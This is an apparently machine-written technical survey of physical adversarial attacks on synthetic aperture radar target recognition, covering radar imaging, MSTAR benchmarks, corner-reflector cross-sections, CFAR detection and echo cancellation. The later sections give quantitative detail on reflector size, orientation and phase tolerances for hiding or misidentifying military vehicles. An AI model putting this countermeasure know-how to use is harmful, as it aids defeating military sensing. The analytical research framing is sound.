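# Physical adversarial objects against radar target recognition

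## How a radar image of a vehicle is made and how software names it

A physical adversarial object is an object or surface designed or placed to make a recognition model err when a sensor images it. The sensor here is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. The model is part of an automatic target recognition (ATR) system, software that finds objects in such images and assigns each to a class, such as a particular type of tank or truck. Most of the proposed adversarial objects are small metal reflectors on or around a vehicle. Others are coatings, or panels that switch their reflection electronically. The work so far has been done in simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues, who simulated a reflector attack in *SAIPAS* (2025, revised October 2026), knew of no validated end-to-end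 test in flight.

An adversarial object meant to fool a camera can be a printed pattern. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with stickers on traffic signs and with specially patterned glasses, because ink changes which light a surface reflects. Most of the vehicle images in this field come from radar that works at about 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of 3.1 cm. A film of ink a small fraction of a millimetre thick barely affects such a wave, and the steel underneath reflects it as before. Changing a radar image from the ground requires changing the echo, which depends on the shape of the metal, the angle at which the wave meets it, and the material. For this reason, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, conclude that attacks designed for cameras do not carry over directly to radar.

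### From pulse to image

Lemeire and colleagues simulate the whole process from radar pulse to image. They take the range, frequency and bandwidth from the records that accompany real vehicle images, and estimate the aircraft's speed, the pulse length and the pulse rate from comparable radars.

The aircraft flies in a straight line past the scene and sends out 1,200 identical pulses a second. Each pulse lasts 5 microseconds and is a chirp, a signal whose frequency sweeps steadily across a band, here 591 MHz wide. Everything on the ground returns a little of each pulse. An echo from a point at distance r arrives after 2r/c, where c is the speed of light, so an echo from 4,500 m away takes 30 microseconds. The receiver removes the carrier frequency and samples what remains, keeping the echo's strength and its phase (where the wave is in its cycle). The samples fill a table with two time axes,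 one within each pulse and one from pulse to pulse. A focusing algorithm turns the table into an image.

Focusing in range, the direction away from the radar, has to overcome the length of the pulse. A 5-microsecond pulse is 1.5 km long in space, and the echoes from the front and back of a vehicle overlap almost completely. The chirp solves this. Since the frequency marks each instant of the pulse, the processor can match the echo against the known sweep and compress it into a spike about 1/B wide in time, where B is the bandwidth. Two points a distance d apart in range return echoes 2d/c apart in time. Setting 2d/c equal to 1/B gives the range resolution:

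d = c/2B = (3 × 10⁸ m/s) / (2 × 591 × 10⁶ Hz) ≈ 0.25 m

The formula does not include the distance to the scene or the length of the pulse, so a radar several kilometres away can separate points one or two hand widths apart. In practice, the processor also applies a weighting that suppresses false echoes beside strong ones but blurs the image somewhat. These images usually have a resolution of 0.3 m, or one foot.

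Resolution in the other direction, along the flight path, comes from the aircraft's motion. As the aircraft moves, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a way that depends on where the point lies, and the phase of the echo shifts by a full cycle for every 1.6 cm of change. In a process called coherent combination, the processor takes one position at a time, corrects the phases of all the echoes as if they came from there, and adds them up. Echoes that did come from there reinforce one another, and the rest largely cancel.

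The image shows finer detail when the radar's line of sight swings through a wider angle during the pass. Peng and colleagues calculate the size of a cell as λ/(4 sin(φ/2)), where λ is the wavelength and φ is that angle. They use a φ of 0.051 radians (2.9°), which gives a cell size of 0.31 m. At a range of 4,500 m, the aircraft has to fly about 230 m to cover that angle. At the 50 m/s that Lemeire and colleagues assume, this takes under five seconds, during which the radar sends about 5,500 pulses.

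Each pixel in the radar image is a complex number, with a strength and a phase. Recognition software usually discards the phase and uses the magnitude, which forms a greyscale picture. A vehicle seven metres long and three and a half metres wide covers about 28 by 14 resolution cells of a quarter of a metre, or roughly 400 in all, which gives a network very little detail for telling one armoured vehicle from another. Processors often pad the data to make the pixels smaller than the cells, but this smooths the picture without adding detail.

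Every step up to the complex image is linear, so the image of a vehicle with a reflector beside it is close to the sum of their separate images, as long as the radar waves do not bounce between the two. Simulated attacks depend on this, because it lets researchers compute a reflector's echo and add it to a recording of a real vehicle without another radar flight.

### Speckle, shadow and viewing angle

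The image stops being linear in the echoes once the processor takes the magnitude. Two equal echoes in the same cell can combine to twice the amplitude or cancel, depending on their phases. A cell of grass contains many blades and stones, each with a weak echo, and the sum is large or small by chance. Neighbouring patches of identical grass therefore differ in brightness, which gives the image a coarse grain called speckle. Speckle is part of how the image forms, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, that it also carries statistical information about the surface. Filtering out speckle therefore loses some of that information.

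In a radar image, a vehicle hardly looks like a vehicle. When the wavelength is much shorter than the object, the total echo is approximately the sum of echoes from a limited number of scattering centres. These are small parts from which strong echoes appear to come, such as a corner where two plates meet, an edge or a curved surface. A large flat side that faces away from the radar reflects the wave elsewhere, as a tilted mirror does, and appears dark. Radar cross-section (RCS) measures how strongly an object returns energy toward the receiver, and a vehicle's RCS varies greatly with direction. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) states that only a trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between such images.

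A vehicle casts a radar shadow on the ground behind it, where the beam does not reach. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, which is the angle of the beam below the horizontal. A vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow about 9.3 m long at 15° and 8.2 m long at 17°. The shadow can therefore be longer than the vehicle, and it preserves some of the vehicle's outline. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) cites an experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which the shadow alone, with the vehicle masked out, was enough for 77.0% accuracy on ten vehicle types.

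The viewing angle consists of azimuth, the direction around the vehicle, and incidence, which is measured from the vertical (90° minus the depression angle). Zhou and colleagues warn that even fairly small changes in either may alter the dominant scattering centres. One reason is that plates and corners turn toward the radar or away from it. The other is interference between echoes inside a single cell. If two scattering centres in a cell are 20 cm apart, side by side across the radar's line of sight, they are at the same distance from the radar and their echoes add. Turning the vehicle by a little over two degrees puts one of them 8 mm farther away than the other. The round trip then differs by half a wavelength, so the two echoes cancel and the bright point disappears from the image.

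Radar images of the same vehicle taken one degree of azimuth apart are mostly alike, and Shaya treats images at neighbouring azimuths as near-duplicates, but the differences grow with the angle. Shaya measured the effect of depression angle on *ATRNet-STAR*, a newer collection by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) that covers 40 civilian vehicle types at four depression angles. Networks trained at one depression angle scored 83 to 89% on new images from that angle. They averaged 58% at angles 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

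Some recognition software is designed to account for the vehicle's orientation. *Pose-informed deep learning method for SAR ATR* (2020) describes a system that first estimates which way the vehicle points, then passes the image to a network trained only on similar orientations. Sensitivity to orientation also affects attackers, because a change to the echo that works from one direction may have no effect from another.

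### Detector and classifier

A modern radar image can cover a wide area, and a vehicle takes up only a tiny part of it, so recognition proceeds in stages. Zhou and colleagues trace the classical sequence of stages to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in 1993. Novak, Owirka and Netishen published an overview of one such end-to-end system in the *Lincoln Laboratory Journal*.

A fast prescreener scans the whole scene for places that might hold a target. The standard method compares each pixel with a threshold set from the surrounding clutter, so that the rate of false alarms stays constant across different terrain. A discriminator then examines these places more closely and discards rocks, trees and other natural clutter. Each remaining candidate goes to the classifier as a small cut-out image, called a chip. Zhou and colleagues group the first two stages together as detection,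 so the detector finds possible targets and the classifier identifies them.

Sandia National Laboratories has described a working on-board system that identifies 34 military ground vehicles in near real time. Its training images all come from electromagnetic simulations using computer models of the vehicles, with no real radar data.

Over the past decade, neural networks have replaced earlier classifiers in research. AConvNet, which recurs in the attack papers, is small. Peng and colleagues count 303,498 adjustable weights in it, against almost 129 million in VGG11, a network from ordinary computer vision. AConvNet takes in a patch of 88 by 88 pixels, gives each class a score, and outputs the class with the highest score. Unless the designer adds a way to reject inputs, the network has to assign one of its classes to whatever it receives, even a boulder. Most published attacks start with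 a chip already cut out around the vehicle, so they don't show whether a detector would have found the vehicle.

### The MSTAR images

Nearly all of these experiments use one set of images, from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of two US military research bodies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) presents the programme as an effort to advance model-based recognition, in which software predicts how a target should look under the current conditions and needs no retraining for new ones. The public images later became the standard test for a different approach, networks that learn from examples.

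The set contains ten classes of ground vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, an air-defence gun, a truck and a bulldozer. An airborne X-band radar (around 9.6 GHz) recorded them at one-foot resolution, transmitting and receiving horizontally polarised waves. Each chip shows a single vehicle, roughly in the middle, and researchers commonly use 128 by 128 pixels of it. The set is especially useful for studying attacks because the radar imaged each vehicle from all the way round. Lemeire and colleagues count between 195 and 299 images per class at each of the two main depression angles, so the average step in azimuth is between one and two degrees. They list only three of the ten classes at depressions of 30° and 45°.

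By convention, researchers train a network on the images taken at a 17° depression angle and test it on those taken at 15°. The number of images varies between papers. Peng and colleagues use one individual vehicle per class, with 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) gives 3,671 and 3,203, including three variants each of the BMP-2 and the T-72.

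Scores on this test are already close to 100%. Eight networks tested by Peng and colleagues scored between 96.3 and 98.1%, and Shaya got 99.1% with a more recent one. The five networks that Lemeire and colleagues attacked scored between 98.8 and 99.7%, though on a different division of the data, with 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. If such a division puts images from neighbouring azimuths in both the training and test sets, the test becomes easier, which may account for part of the difference. Liu and colleagues call performance on MSTAR saturated and criticize its ideal conditions, including a grass background that itself gives networks clues, yet they find that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. The high scores are useful for research on attacks because when a network classifies 99% of untouched images correctly, the attack causes nearly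 every error that follows it.

### Adversarial examples and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Peng and colleagues state the usual version formally. Let x be an image, y its true class and F the classifier. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ y, with D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

where D measures how far the altered image is from the original and ε is the most that the attacker allows. D may count the pixels that changed, add up the energy of the change, or take the largest change in any one pixel. The bound is there so that a person who looks at the picture notices nothing.

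An attacker who has the network can easily find δ. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest ways to do this, computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, then changes the pixel by ε in that direction. Each change has little effect on its own, but a patch of 88 by 88 pixels has 7,744 of them, and their effects on the loss add up.

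This recipe assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model in full. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and must train a substitute network, build the perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation also fools the real system. An attack transfers if it works against a different model from the one it was built on. For a military opponent, transfer is presumably a more realistic measure than white-box success, because militaries don't share the weights of their targeting systems.

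The usual measure of an attack is its fooling rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the attack. For example, if a network classifies 190 of 200 images correctly, and the attacker then alters all 200 and causes it to misclassify 57 of those 190, the fooling rate is 57/190, or 30%. The ten images that the network misclassified before the attack do not count.

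Papers calculate the rate differently. Lemeire and colleagues calculate it for each class and average the ten results. Peng and colleagues start from 1,000 images that all eight of their networks classify correctly, so their denominator is the whole set. Both count every wrong class equally, whether the network classifies a tank as another type of tank or as a bulldozer, so a high rate may be less alarming than it looks.

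The first adversarial examples against SAR classifiers, from about 2020 to 2022, altered pixels directly. According to Peng and colleagues, the early papers applied computer vision algorithms, such as the fast gradient sign method, to radar image chips. The networks proved extremely vulnerable to very small changes. The examples also transferred well between quite different networks, and the wrong answers tended to fall into the same few classes regardless of the model or attack. Later papers tried to generate perturbations faster. One group trained a generative network to produce them directly instead of searching for each one. Others tried to make the altered images look physically plausible, but Lemeire and colleagues observe that this still leaves open how anyone would physically produce the changes.

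The main problem with pixel attacks is that the operator's own processor creates the pixels and passes them to the classifier. An attacker who could edit them would already have broken into the operator's computers and would have little need for a subtle perturbation. Someone on the ground controls only the objects in the scene, their angles, and their materials.

An attacker also cannot simply build a pixel pattern out of objects. The echo of a single point spreads into neighbouring pixels as a bright core with fainter side lobes, so an attacker cannot freely brighten one pixel and darken the next. To reproduce a gradient-sign pattern, an attacker would have to tune the echo from every quarter of a metre of grass around the vehicle, and the result would work for only one flight path. Peng and colleagues add that very faint perturbations are sensitive to the random noise and filtering in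 a real processing chain.

The bound ε also loses most of its purpose when the attack uses physical objects. Lemeire and colleagues argue that people read SAR images so poorly that the operator probably relies on software, so an extra bright spot need not be invisible. The attacker is instead limited by the number and size of the reflectors, each of which must return enough energy to register beside the vehicle's own scattering centres.

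## How strongly a small reflector shows up

Whether a metal reflector shows up beside a vehicle depends on its radar cross-section (RCS). A simple reflector's size and the radar's wavelength determine its RCS, which changes very steeply with both.

### Radar cross-section and the decibel scale

Let Sᵢ be the power density of the radar wave when it reaches an object, in watts per square metre, and Sᵣ the power density of the echo when it arrives back at the receiver, a distance r away. The RCS, with the symbol σ, is

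σ = 4πr² × Sᵣ / Sᵢ

Since 4πr² is the surface area of a sphere of radius r, σ is the area of an imaginary object that would catch the incoming power, spread it evenly in every direction, and produce the same echo. At long range Sᵣ falls as 1/r², so the distance cancels out. The transmitter's power also cancels, so σ is a property of the object for a given direction, frequency and polarisation.

RCS is an area, but it can be far larger or smaller than the object's physical size. A large metal sphere has an RCS equal to the area of its outline. A flat square plate 30 cm on a side, facing a 9.6 GHz radar head-on, reflects the power that falls on its 0.09 m² back in a narrow beam. The beam is 4πA/λ² times as strong as it would be if the same power spread evenly in all directions, where A is the plate's area and λ is the wavelength. Multiplying the plate's area by this factor gives an RCS of 4πA²/λ²,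 or 104 m². A metal sphere would have to be 11.5 m across to have the same RCS.

RCS values span a wide range, so engineers usually convert them to decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm), calculated as 10 log₁₀ σ with σ in square metres. On this scale, 0.1 m² is −10 dBsm, 1 m² is 0 dBsm, 10 m² is 10 dBsm and 100 m² is 20 dBsm. A difference of 3 dB is about a factor of two in RCS. Brightness in a magnitude image is proportional to the square root of RCS, so a reflector with 100 times the RCS makes a point only ten times as bright.

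### Why three plates send the wave back

The flat plate has a large RCS because it faces the radar exactly. If it tilts by 3°, one edge lies 1.6 cm farther from the radar than the opposite edge. The round-trip difference is a full wavelength, so the echoes from different parts of the plate cancel almost completely. *Radar Cross Section Measurements of a Test Target* reports measurements of this behaviour on a six-inch plate, taken every 0.2° over 22° of azimuth, that agreed well with theory.

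A flat plate reverses the part of a wave's motion that is perpendicular to it and leaves the rest unchanged, so it returns the wave to the radar only when it faces the radar directly. A trihedral avoids this problem by using three plates at right angles, each of which reverses a different component. A wave travelling in the direction (x, y, z) might leave the first plate as (−x, y, z), the second as (−x, −y, z) and the third as (−x, −y, −z), which points straight back at the radar. The order of the bounces does not matter, and the trihedral does not have to face the radar exactly.

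The return is strongest along the trihedral's axis of symmetry, the direction that makes the same angle, 35.3°, with all three plates. Doerry (2008), in *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing*, derives the peak value for triangular plates by treating the trihedral as a flat plate that always faces the radar. Let a be the length of the edges where the plates meet. The opening is then an equilateral triangle with an area of (√3/2)a². Rays that enter near its three tips miss one of the plates and leave in another direction. A hexagon with an area of a²/√3 remains, two thirds of the opening, and putting this area into the flat-plate formula gives

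σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ² (triangular plates)

With square plates, the useful area along the axis is √3a², three times as large, and the RCS is nine times as large:

σ = 12πa⁴ / λ² (square plates)

For a = 0.3 m at 9.6 GHz (λ = 3.125 cm), the triangular trihedral has a peak RCS of 35 m² (15.4 dBsm) and the square one 313 m² (25.0 dBsm). The square version uses twice as much metal.

Because RCS scales with the fourth power of edge length, it falls quickly as a reflector gets smaller. Halving the edge to 15 cm cuts the area to a quarter. The reflector then catches a quarter of the power and concentrates it a quarter as strongly, so the RCS falls by a factor of sixteen, or 12 dB. The triangular trihedral drops to 2.2 m² (3.4 dBsm) and the square one to 20 m² (12.9 dBsm). In a magnitude image, the reflector's point is a quarter as bright as before.

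### How a reflector compares with a vehicle

Even the smallest of these reflectors stands out from bare ground. Garthwaite (2017), in *On the Design of Radar Corner Reflectors for Deformation Monitoring*, assumes that at X-band each square metre of ground has a radar cross-section of about 0.1 m². A one-foot-square cell then has a cross-section of about 0.009 m², and the 15 cm triangular trihedral has more than 200 times that. The reflector stands out much less against the vehicle, which returns a far stronger signal than the ground.

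*Radar Cross Section Statistics of Ground Vehicles at Ku-band* (Raynal, Bickel and colleagues, 2011) records the brightest pixel in each of a set of calibrated vehicle images from Sandia's target recognition database, which includes MSTAR. The subset closest to the MSTAR conditions covers 37 large vehicles, such as tanks, launchers, trucks and bulldozers, imaged at X-band with one-foot resolution and horizontal polarisation. Across some 200,000 samples, the median radar cross section was 5.4 dBsm (3.5 m²). The arithmetic mean was much higher, at 14.5 dBsm (28 m²), because a few directions produce extremely strong echoes.

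Seen along its axis, a 30 cm triangular trihedral has about ten times the RCS of the median vehicle's brightest pixel and appears about three times as bright. A 15 cm triangular trihedral falls slightly below the median, but one with square plates is well above it.

The brightest pixel is the relevant comparison because a vehicle's echo tends to be concentrated. Raynal and colleagues examined 28 images of four derelict M-47 tanks, taken from seven directions, and saw several scattering centres of equal strength in only two. Most of the others had one dominant bright point, possibly a corner formed by the turret and the top of the hull. The load bed of a pickup truck also acted as a trihedral. An artificial reflector therefore has to stand out against the corner reflectors that vehicles form by accident.

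A vehicle's RCS also depends strongly on direction. In the conference slides of Raynal and colleagues, the average RCS of large vehicles at a depression angle of 5° is about 7 dBsm (5 m²) from most directions, but 20 dBsm (100 m²) from the side and about 5 dB less than that from the front and rear. Flat sides form a right angle with the ground, which produces a flash when the radar faces them squarely. From the side, the vehicle can therefore have a larger RCS than the 30 cm triangular trihedral. The RCS can also change abruptly with angle. Raynal and colleagues cite Palubinskas and Runge's measurements of a Volkswagen Golf, in which the RCS varied by more than 10 dB within 0.35° of azimuth.

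All these values describe a single pixel, whereas published figures for a vehicle's RCS often refer to the whole vehicle. In a coarse radar, one resolution cell combines all the echoes from the vehicle. Raynal and colleagues compared the two measures by blurring their Ku-band images (wavelength about 1.8 cm) from a resolution of four inches to one of 10 m. Across large and civilian vehicles, the median RCS of the brightest pixel rose from 11.7 to 19.4 dBsm, or from 15 to 87 m². Doerry gives 20.5 dBsm (112 m²) for a 12-inch triangular trihedral in the same band. That is more than seven times the fine-resolution median, but only about 1.3 times the whole-vehicle median. The fine resolution that helps a classifier tell vehicles apart therefore also makes a small reflector stand out.

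These medians are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The median for a set of 18 large vehicles at Ku-band was 14.1 dBsm, almost 9 dB above the X-band figure, even though the smaller resolution cells should have made the brightest pixel dimmer. The vehicles, polarisation and radar all differed between the two sets.

### How the return falls away from the axis

The trihedral still sends the wave back when the radar is off its axis, but less of the opening takes part. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the cosines of the angles between the line of sight and the three edges where the plates meet, from smallest to largest, and let s be their sum. Doerry's formula for triangular plates is

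σ = (4πa⁴/λ²) × (s − 2/s)² when c₁ + c₂ ≥ c₃

σ = (4πa⁴/λ²) × (4c₁c₂/s)² otherwise

On the axis, all three cosines are 1/√3, so the first line reduces to the peak formula. A similar pair of expressions covers square plates. The table gives values from both pairs for a trihedral with 30 cm edges at 9.6 GHz, standing with one plate flat on the ground. Its axis points 35.3° above the horizontal, while the standard MSTAR test images have a depression angle of 15°. The values include only three-bounce paths and exclude any contribution from the ground.

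| Azimuth away from the axis | Triangular, radar at 35.3° | Triangular, radar at 15° | Square, radar at 35.3° | Square, radar at 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 35 m² | 16 m² | 313 m² | 63 m² |
| 10° | 31 m² | 13 m² | 185 m² | 46 m² |
| 20° | 22 m² | 7.8 m² | 92 m² | 24 m² |
| 30° | 10 m² | 3.4 m² | 32 m² | 8.0 m² |
| 40° | 1.3 m² | 0.5 m² | 3.5 m² | 0.9 m² |

A trihedral with triangular plates has a lower peak return than one with square plates, but its return stays close to the peak over a wider range of angles. Doerry puts the range within 3 dB of the peak at nearly 50° in azimuth and 40° in elevation, compared with a cone 23° wide for square plates. When the edges are of equal length, the square trihedral still gives a stronger return at every angle.

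At 15° depression, the triangular trihedral's RCS is less than half its peak even at the best azimuth. At 30° to either side of that azimuth, it drops to 3.4 m², about the same as the median vehicle's brightest pixel.

A trihedral covers a quarter of the azimuth circle because its two upright plates stand at right angles. The radar illuminates both inner faces only within a 90° sector, and outside it the three-bounce path disappears. Lemeire and colleagues, following Knott, therefore assume a strong return over 90° and ignore any return outside it. This overstates the return near the ends of the sector, since a triangular trihedral 40° off its axis in azimuth has lost 96% of its peak RCS. At the edge, one upright plate and the floor plate can still return the wave in two bounces, but only over a narrow range of angles. Four trihedrals facing outward would therefore cover the whole circle,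 though the return would be weak near where their sectors meet.

Tilting the trihedral forward so that its axis points at a low-flying radar recovers the lost strength, but Doerry and Brock (2009) note in *Radar cross section of triangular trihedral reflector with extended bottom plate* that this brings other problems. The wave can now also travel to and from the trihedral by way of the ground, and this second echo adds to the direct one or partly cancels it. In Doerry's example, the trihedral's axis points 10° above the horizontal. Over perfectly reflecting ground, the combined RCS could lie anywhere from 9.7 dB below the expected value to 4.5 dB above it. If each bounce off the ground loses 6 dB, which is realistic for vertical polarisation over dry soil, the range shrinks to between −1.6 and +1.4 dB.

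Ground reflects horizontally polarised waves better than vertically polarised ones at such shallow angles. With a loss of 3 dB per bounce, the same arithmetic gives −3.5 to +2.5 dB. MSTAR used horizontal polarisation, so this wider range is probably the better guide to the images in most attack papers.

Any support under the reflector also adds an echo. Doerry estimates that a bare metal pole 1 m tall and 10 cm wide has an RCS of about 12 dBsm (16 m²) at Ku-band, because it forms a right angle with the ground.

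### Frequency, polarisation and build quality

A trihedral's peak RCS grows with the square of the frequency, so it triples between 9.6 GHz and the roughly 16.7 GHz (1.8 cm wavelength) of Doerry's examples. Raynal and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier measurements that the RCS of vehicles depends little on frequency. A reflector of a given size therefore stands out more against a vehicle at higher frequencies and much less at lower ones. The trihedral formulas also hold only when the plates are much longer than the wavelength. A 30 cm edge is almost ten wavelengths long at 9.6 GHz but only 1.3 at 1.27 GHz, a frequency some radar satellites use, so the formulas don't apply there.

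Polarisation matters little as long as the radar receives the same polarisation it transmits, because a trihedral returns horizontal waves as horizontal and vertical waves as vertical, with equal strength. A radar that transmits one and receives the other gets almost no echo from a well-aligned trihedral, but still gets a weak one from a vehicle. In measurements by Raynal and colleagues at 5° depression, large vehicles had a median radar cross-section of 6.2 dBsm when the radar transmitted and received horizontally, and −3.7 dBsm when it transmitted one polarisation and received the other. A radar that records both the matching and the opposite polarisation could use this difference to tell a trihedral from part of a vehicle.

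Misaligned plates weaken the echo because the wave no longer returns exactly parallel to its incoming path. An error in one of the right angles turns part of the returning wave by up to about twice that error. The effect on the echo depends on the width of the returning beam, which Doerry estimates by dividing the wavelength by the height of the useful opening. Large reflectors return narrower beams than small ones, so their plates must be aligned more accurately. For a 30 cm trihedral at 9.6 GHz, the beam is about 7° wide, so an error of one degree should do little harm, while an error of several degrees would send much of the echo past the radar. For a 1.5 m trihedral, the beam is only about 1.5° wide, so a one-degree error is serious.

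The effect of roughness can be estimated the same way. Along the axis, a dent of depth h lengthens or shortens the path by about 1.2h. A 1 mm dent shifts the phase by about 4% of a cycle, which hardly matters unless much of the plate is that uneven. A 1 cm dent shifts it by more than a third of a cycle, so the wave from that part of the plate partly cancels the rest. Ordinary sheet metal is smooth enough at this wavelength, but a plate that has buckled in transport may not be.

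### How well the formulas match measurements

Peak formulas treat the wave as a bundle of rays and ignore scattering from the plates' outer edges. *A physical optics/equivalent currents model for the RCS of trihedral corner reflectors* (Balanis and Polycarpou, 1993) presents a fuller model for square and triangular plates. The model traces the rays through the first bounces to find which part of the last plate the wave illuminates, a polygon whose shape changes with the viewing angle. It then calculates the currents that the wave drives there and the field they radiate, and adds the scattering from the edges. In *Radar cross section of trihedral corner reflectors using PO and MEC*, Polycarpou, Balanis and Birtcher (1995) report that predictions from this approach agree very well with experiments and with a direct numerical solution of the field equations.

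Lemeire and colleagues base their simulated reflectors on this work. They add up fifteen paths through the trihedral, of which three have one bounce, six have two and six have three. Their sum has no separate term for the edges, which the 1995 model includes, so the agreement published for that model does not fully apply to their version. The difference should matter most for the smallest reflectors, whose edges are long relative to their area.

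Simple formulas can also be inaccurate for basic shapes. Sorensen's *A dihedral corner reflector model for full polarization calibration of RCS measurements* presents experiments in which the peak RCS of a two-plate reflector differed significantly from the textbook value.

Trihedral corner reflectors are predictable enough to serve as references for radar satellites. In 2018, Geoscience Australia surveyed an array of 40 corner reflectors in Queensland to fix each reflector's position and orientation. AuScope's *Ten years on the radar* reports that the array was installed in 2014 to monitor ground movement in a region of groundwater use and gas extraction, and that space agencies around the world now use it to check their radars. These reflectors stand at surveyed sites chosen for calibration, whereas a trihedral on or beside a vehicle is close to large metal surfaces. Waves that bounce between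 the trihedral and the vehicle could change the trihedral's echo in ways that the formulas for an isolated reflector leave out.

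## Hiding a vehicle and getting it misidentified

A reflector that competes with a vehicle's own scattering centres may change how a classifier labels the vehicle. It also makes that patch of ground brighter, and detectors are designed to pick out bright areas. Hiding a vehicle and getting it misidentified are therefore separate problems, and a measure that helps with one can hurt the other. The literature sometimes uses one term for both. Lemeire and colleagues, for instance, describe an evasion attack as one that manipulates inputs either to escape detection or to cause a misclassification.

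### Four aims

Someone who wants to defeat a radar recognition system can try to do four things:

- **Concealment** lowers the vehicle's return until the detector can no longer tell it from the ground. Absorbing coatings serve this aim, as do shapes that reflect the wave away from the radar.
- **Masking** leaves the vehicle's echo alone and raises the return from everything around it, so that the vehicle disappears among other bright things.
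- **A decoy** gives the detector something to find where there is no vehicle.
- **Misidentification** leaves the vehicle in plain view and changes the class that the software assigns to it.

Jamming is a method that can serve any of these purposes. An active jammer transmits either noise that masks the target's echoes or false echoes that imitate a target. Lemeire and colleagues define passive jamming as degrading a radar's function by reflecting or absorbing waves without emitting any. By that definition, a corner reflector is a passive jammer whether it is used as a decoy or as an adversarial object.

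A decoy tank copies the radar appearance of a real tank, and a good copy should fool both human analysts and software. The designer of an adversarial object instead tests candidate layouts on a recognition model and keeps those that cause errors, whether or not they resemble anything. If the same reflectors scattered at random worked equally well, this optimisation would have added nothing, and it would be misleading to call the layout adversarial.

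Most published reflector attacks aim only at misidentification. Lemeire and colleagues build their attack on AConvNet and test it on several standard image classifiers, chosen because earlier attack papers had used them. None of these networks can output "no vehicle", so even with a fooling rate of 100%, the operator would still know that something was parked there.

Lemeire and colleagues list stealth among the advantages of adversarial attacks. Reflectors are stealthy only in a narrow sense, because the extra bright points they create are visible to anyone, although the operator may not realise that someone put them there on purpose.

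Reflectors might still hide a tank by making it look so unlike a vehicle that the discriminator rejects it as clutter before it reaches the classifier. The tank would then drop out of the results despite its brightness. Experiments that start from a ready-made chip skip the discriminator, so they don't measure how often this would happen.

### What a detector flags

The standard prescreener is a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, which sets its threshold from the surrounding clutter. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a square window slides over the image. The pixel under test is in the middle, surrounded by a guard ring that the detector ignores and then a boundary ring that it uses to estimate the background. The guard ring should be about as large as the largest object of interest,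 so that the vehicle's own echo doesn't leak into the estimate.

The threshold follows from the statistics of speckle. When a cell contains many small scatterers with random phases, the two components of its complex value follow a normal distribution, and its intensity (the square of the magnitude) follows an exponential one. If the mean intensity of the background is μ, the chance that a cell of bare ground exceeds a threshold T is

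P = e^(−T/μ)

Solving for T gives

T = μ ln(1/P)

For a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, times the mean. Even at this threshold, the detector would raise about 11 false alarms per square kilometre at one-foot resolution, because that area contains almost 11 million cells.

This threshold presumes that the detector has the exact mean. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, treats it as an upper bound on performance for that reason. A real detector estimates the mean from N pixels in the boundary ring, and it needs a somewhat higher multiplier to make up for the uncertainty:

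α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

El-Darymli and colleagues illustrate the method with a 9-by-9-pixel window whose boundary ring has N = 56 pixels. For the same false-alarm probability, α is 15.7 with this window and approaches 13.8 as N grows.

Suppose a cell on a vehicle has 30 times the mean intensity of the ground. To fall below the ideal threshold of 13.8 times the mean, it must lose 54% of its intensity. With the 56-pixel ring, a 48% loss is enough.

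Thirty times the mean is low for a vehicle. In X-band measurements by Raynal and colleagues, the median large vehicle's brightest pixel was roughly 370 times as strong as Garthwaite's figure for a one-foot cell of ground. That pixel would have to lose 96% of its intensity, or 14 dB, to fall below the threshold, and every other pixel on the vehicle would have to stay below it too.

These figures depend on the exponential model. El-Darymli and colleagues call other distributions more realistic for ground clutter, and high-resolution images often contain more very bright cells than the exponential model predicts. A detector then needs a higher threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate, which makes hiding somewhat easier, though the margin for a typical vehicle is still wide.

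A reflector usually pushes the image the other way. The 15 cm triangular trihedral, seen along its axis on open ground, has about 240 times the intensity of the cell it stands in. That is 17 times the ideal threshold, so the detector would flag the reflector even with no vehicle nearby. If the reflector shares a cell with part of the vehicle, the combined intensity is

I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos φ

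where I₁ and I₂ are the separate intensities and φ is the phase difference between the two echoes. Averaged over all phases, the last term vanishes and the intensities simply add. On average, then, the reflector makes the vehicle easier to detect.

### Cancelling an echo

Individual cases can differ from the average. When cos φ is −1, a reflector could in principle cancel the return from a scattering centre instead of overpowering it.

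The phase of an echo from distance r is 4πr/λ, so moving a reflector a quarter of a wavelength farther away, or 7.8 mm at 9.6 GHz, reverses the sign of its echo. Someone who knew exactly where the radar would be could therefore slide a reflector along the line of sight until its echo was opposite in phase to that of a bright corner on the vehicle.

Cancellation is difficult because the two echoes must match so closely. If they are equally strong but their phases are off from exact opposition by an angle ε, a fraction 4 sin²(ε/2) of the original intensity remains. To bring the cell at 30 times the mean below the ideal threshold, ε must stay under 40°, or 1.7 mm of distance. For the median vehicle's brightest pixel, ε must stay under 11°, or about half a millimetre. A vehicle settling on its suspension could move farther than that.

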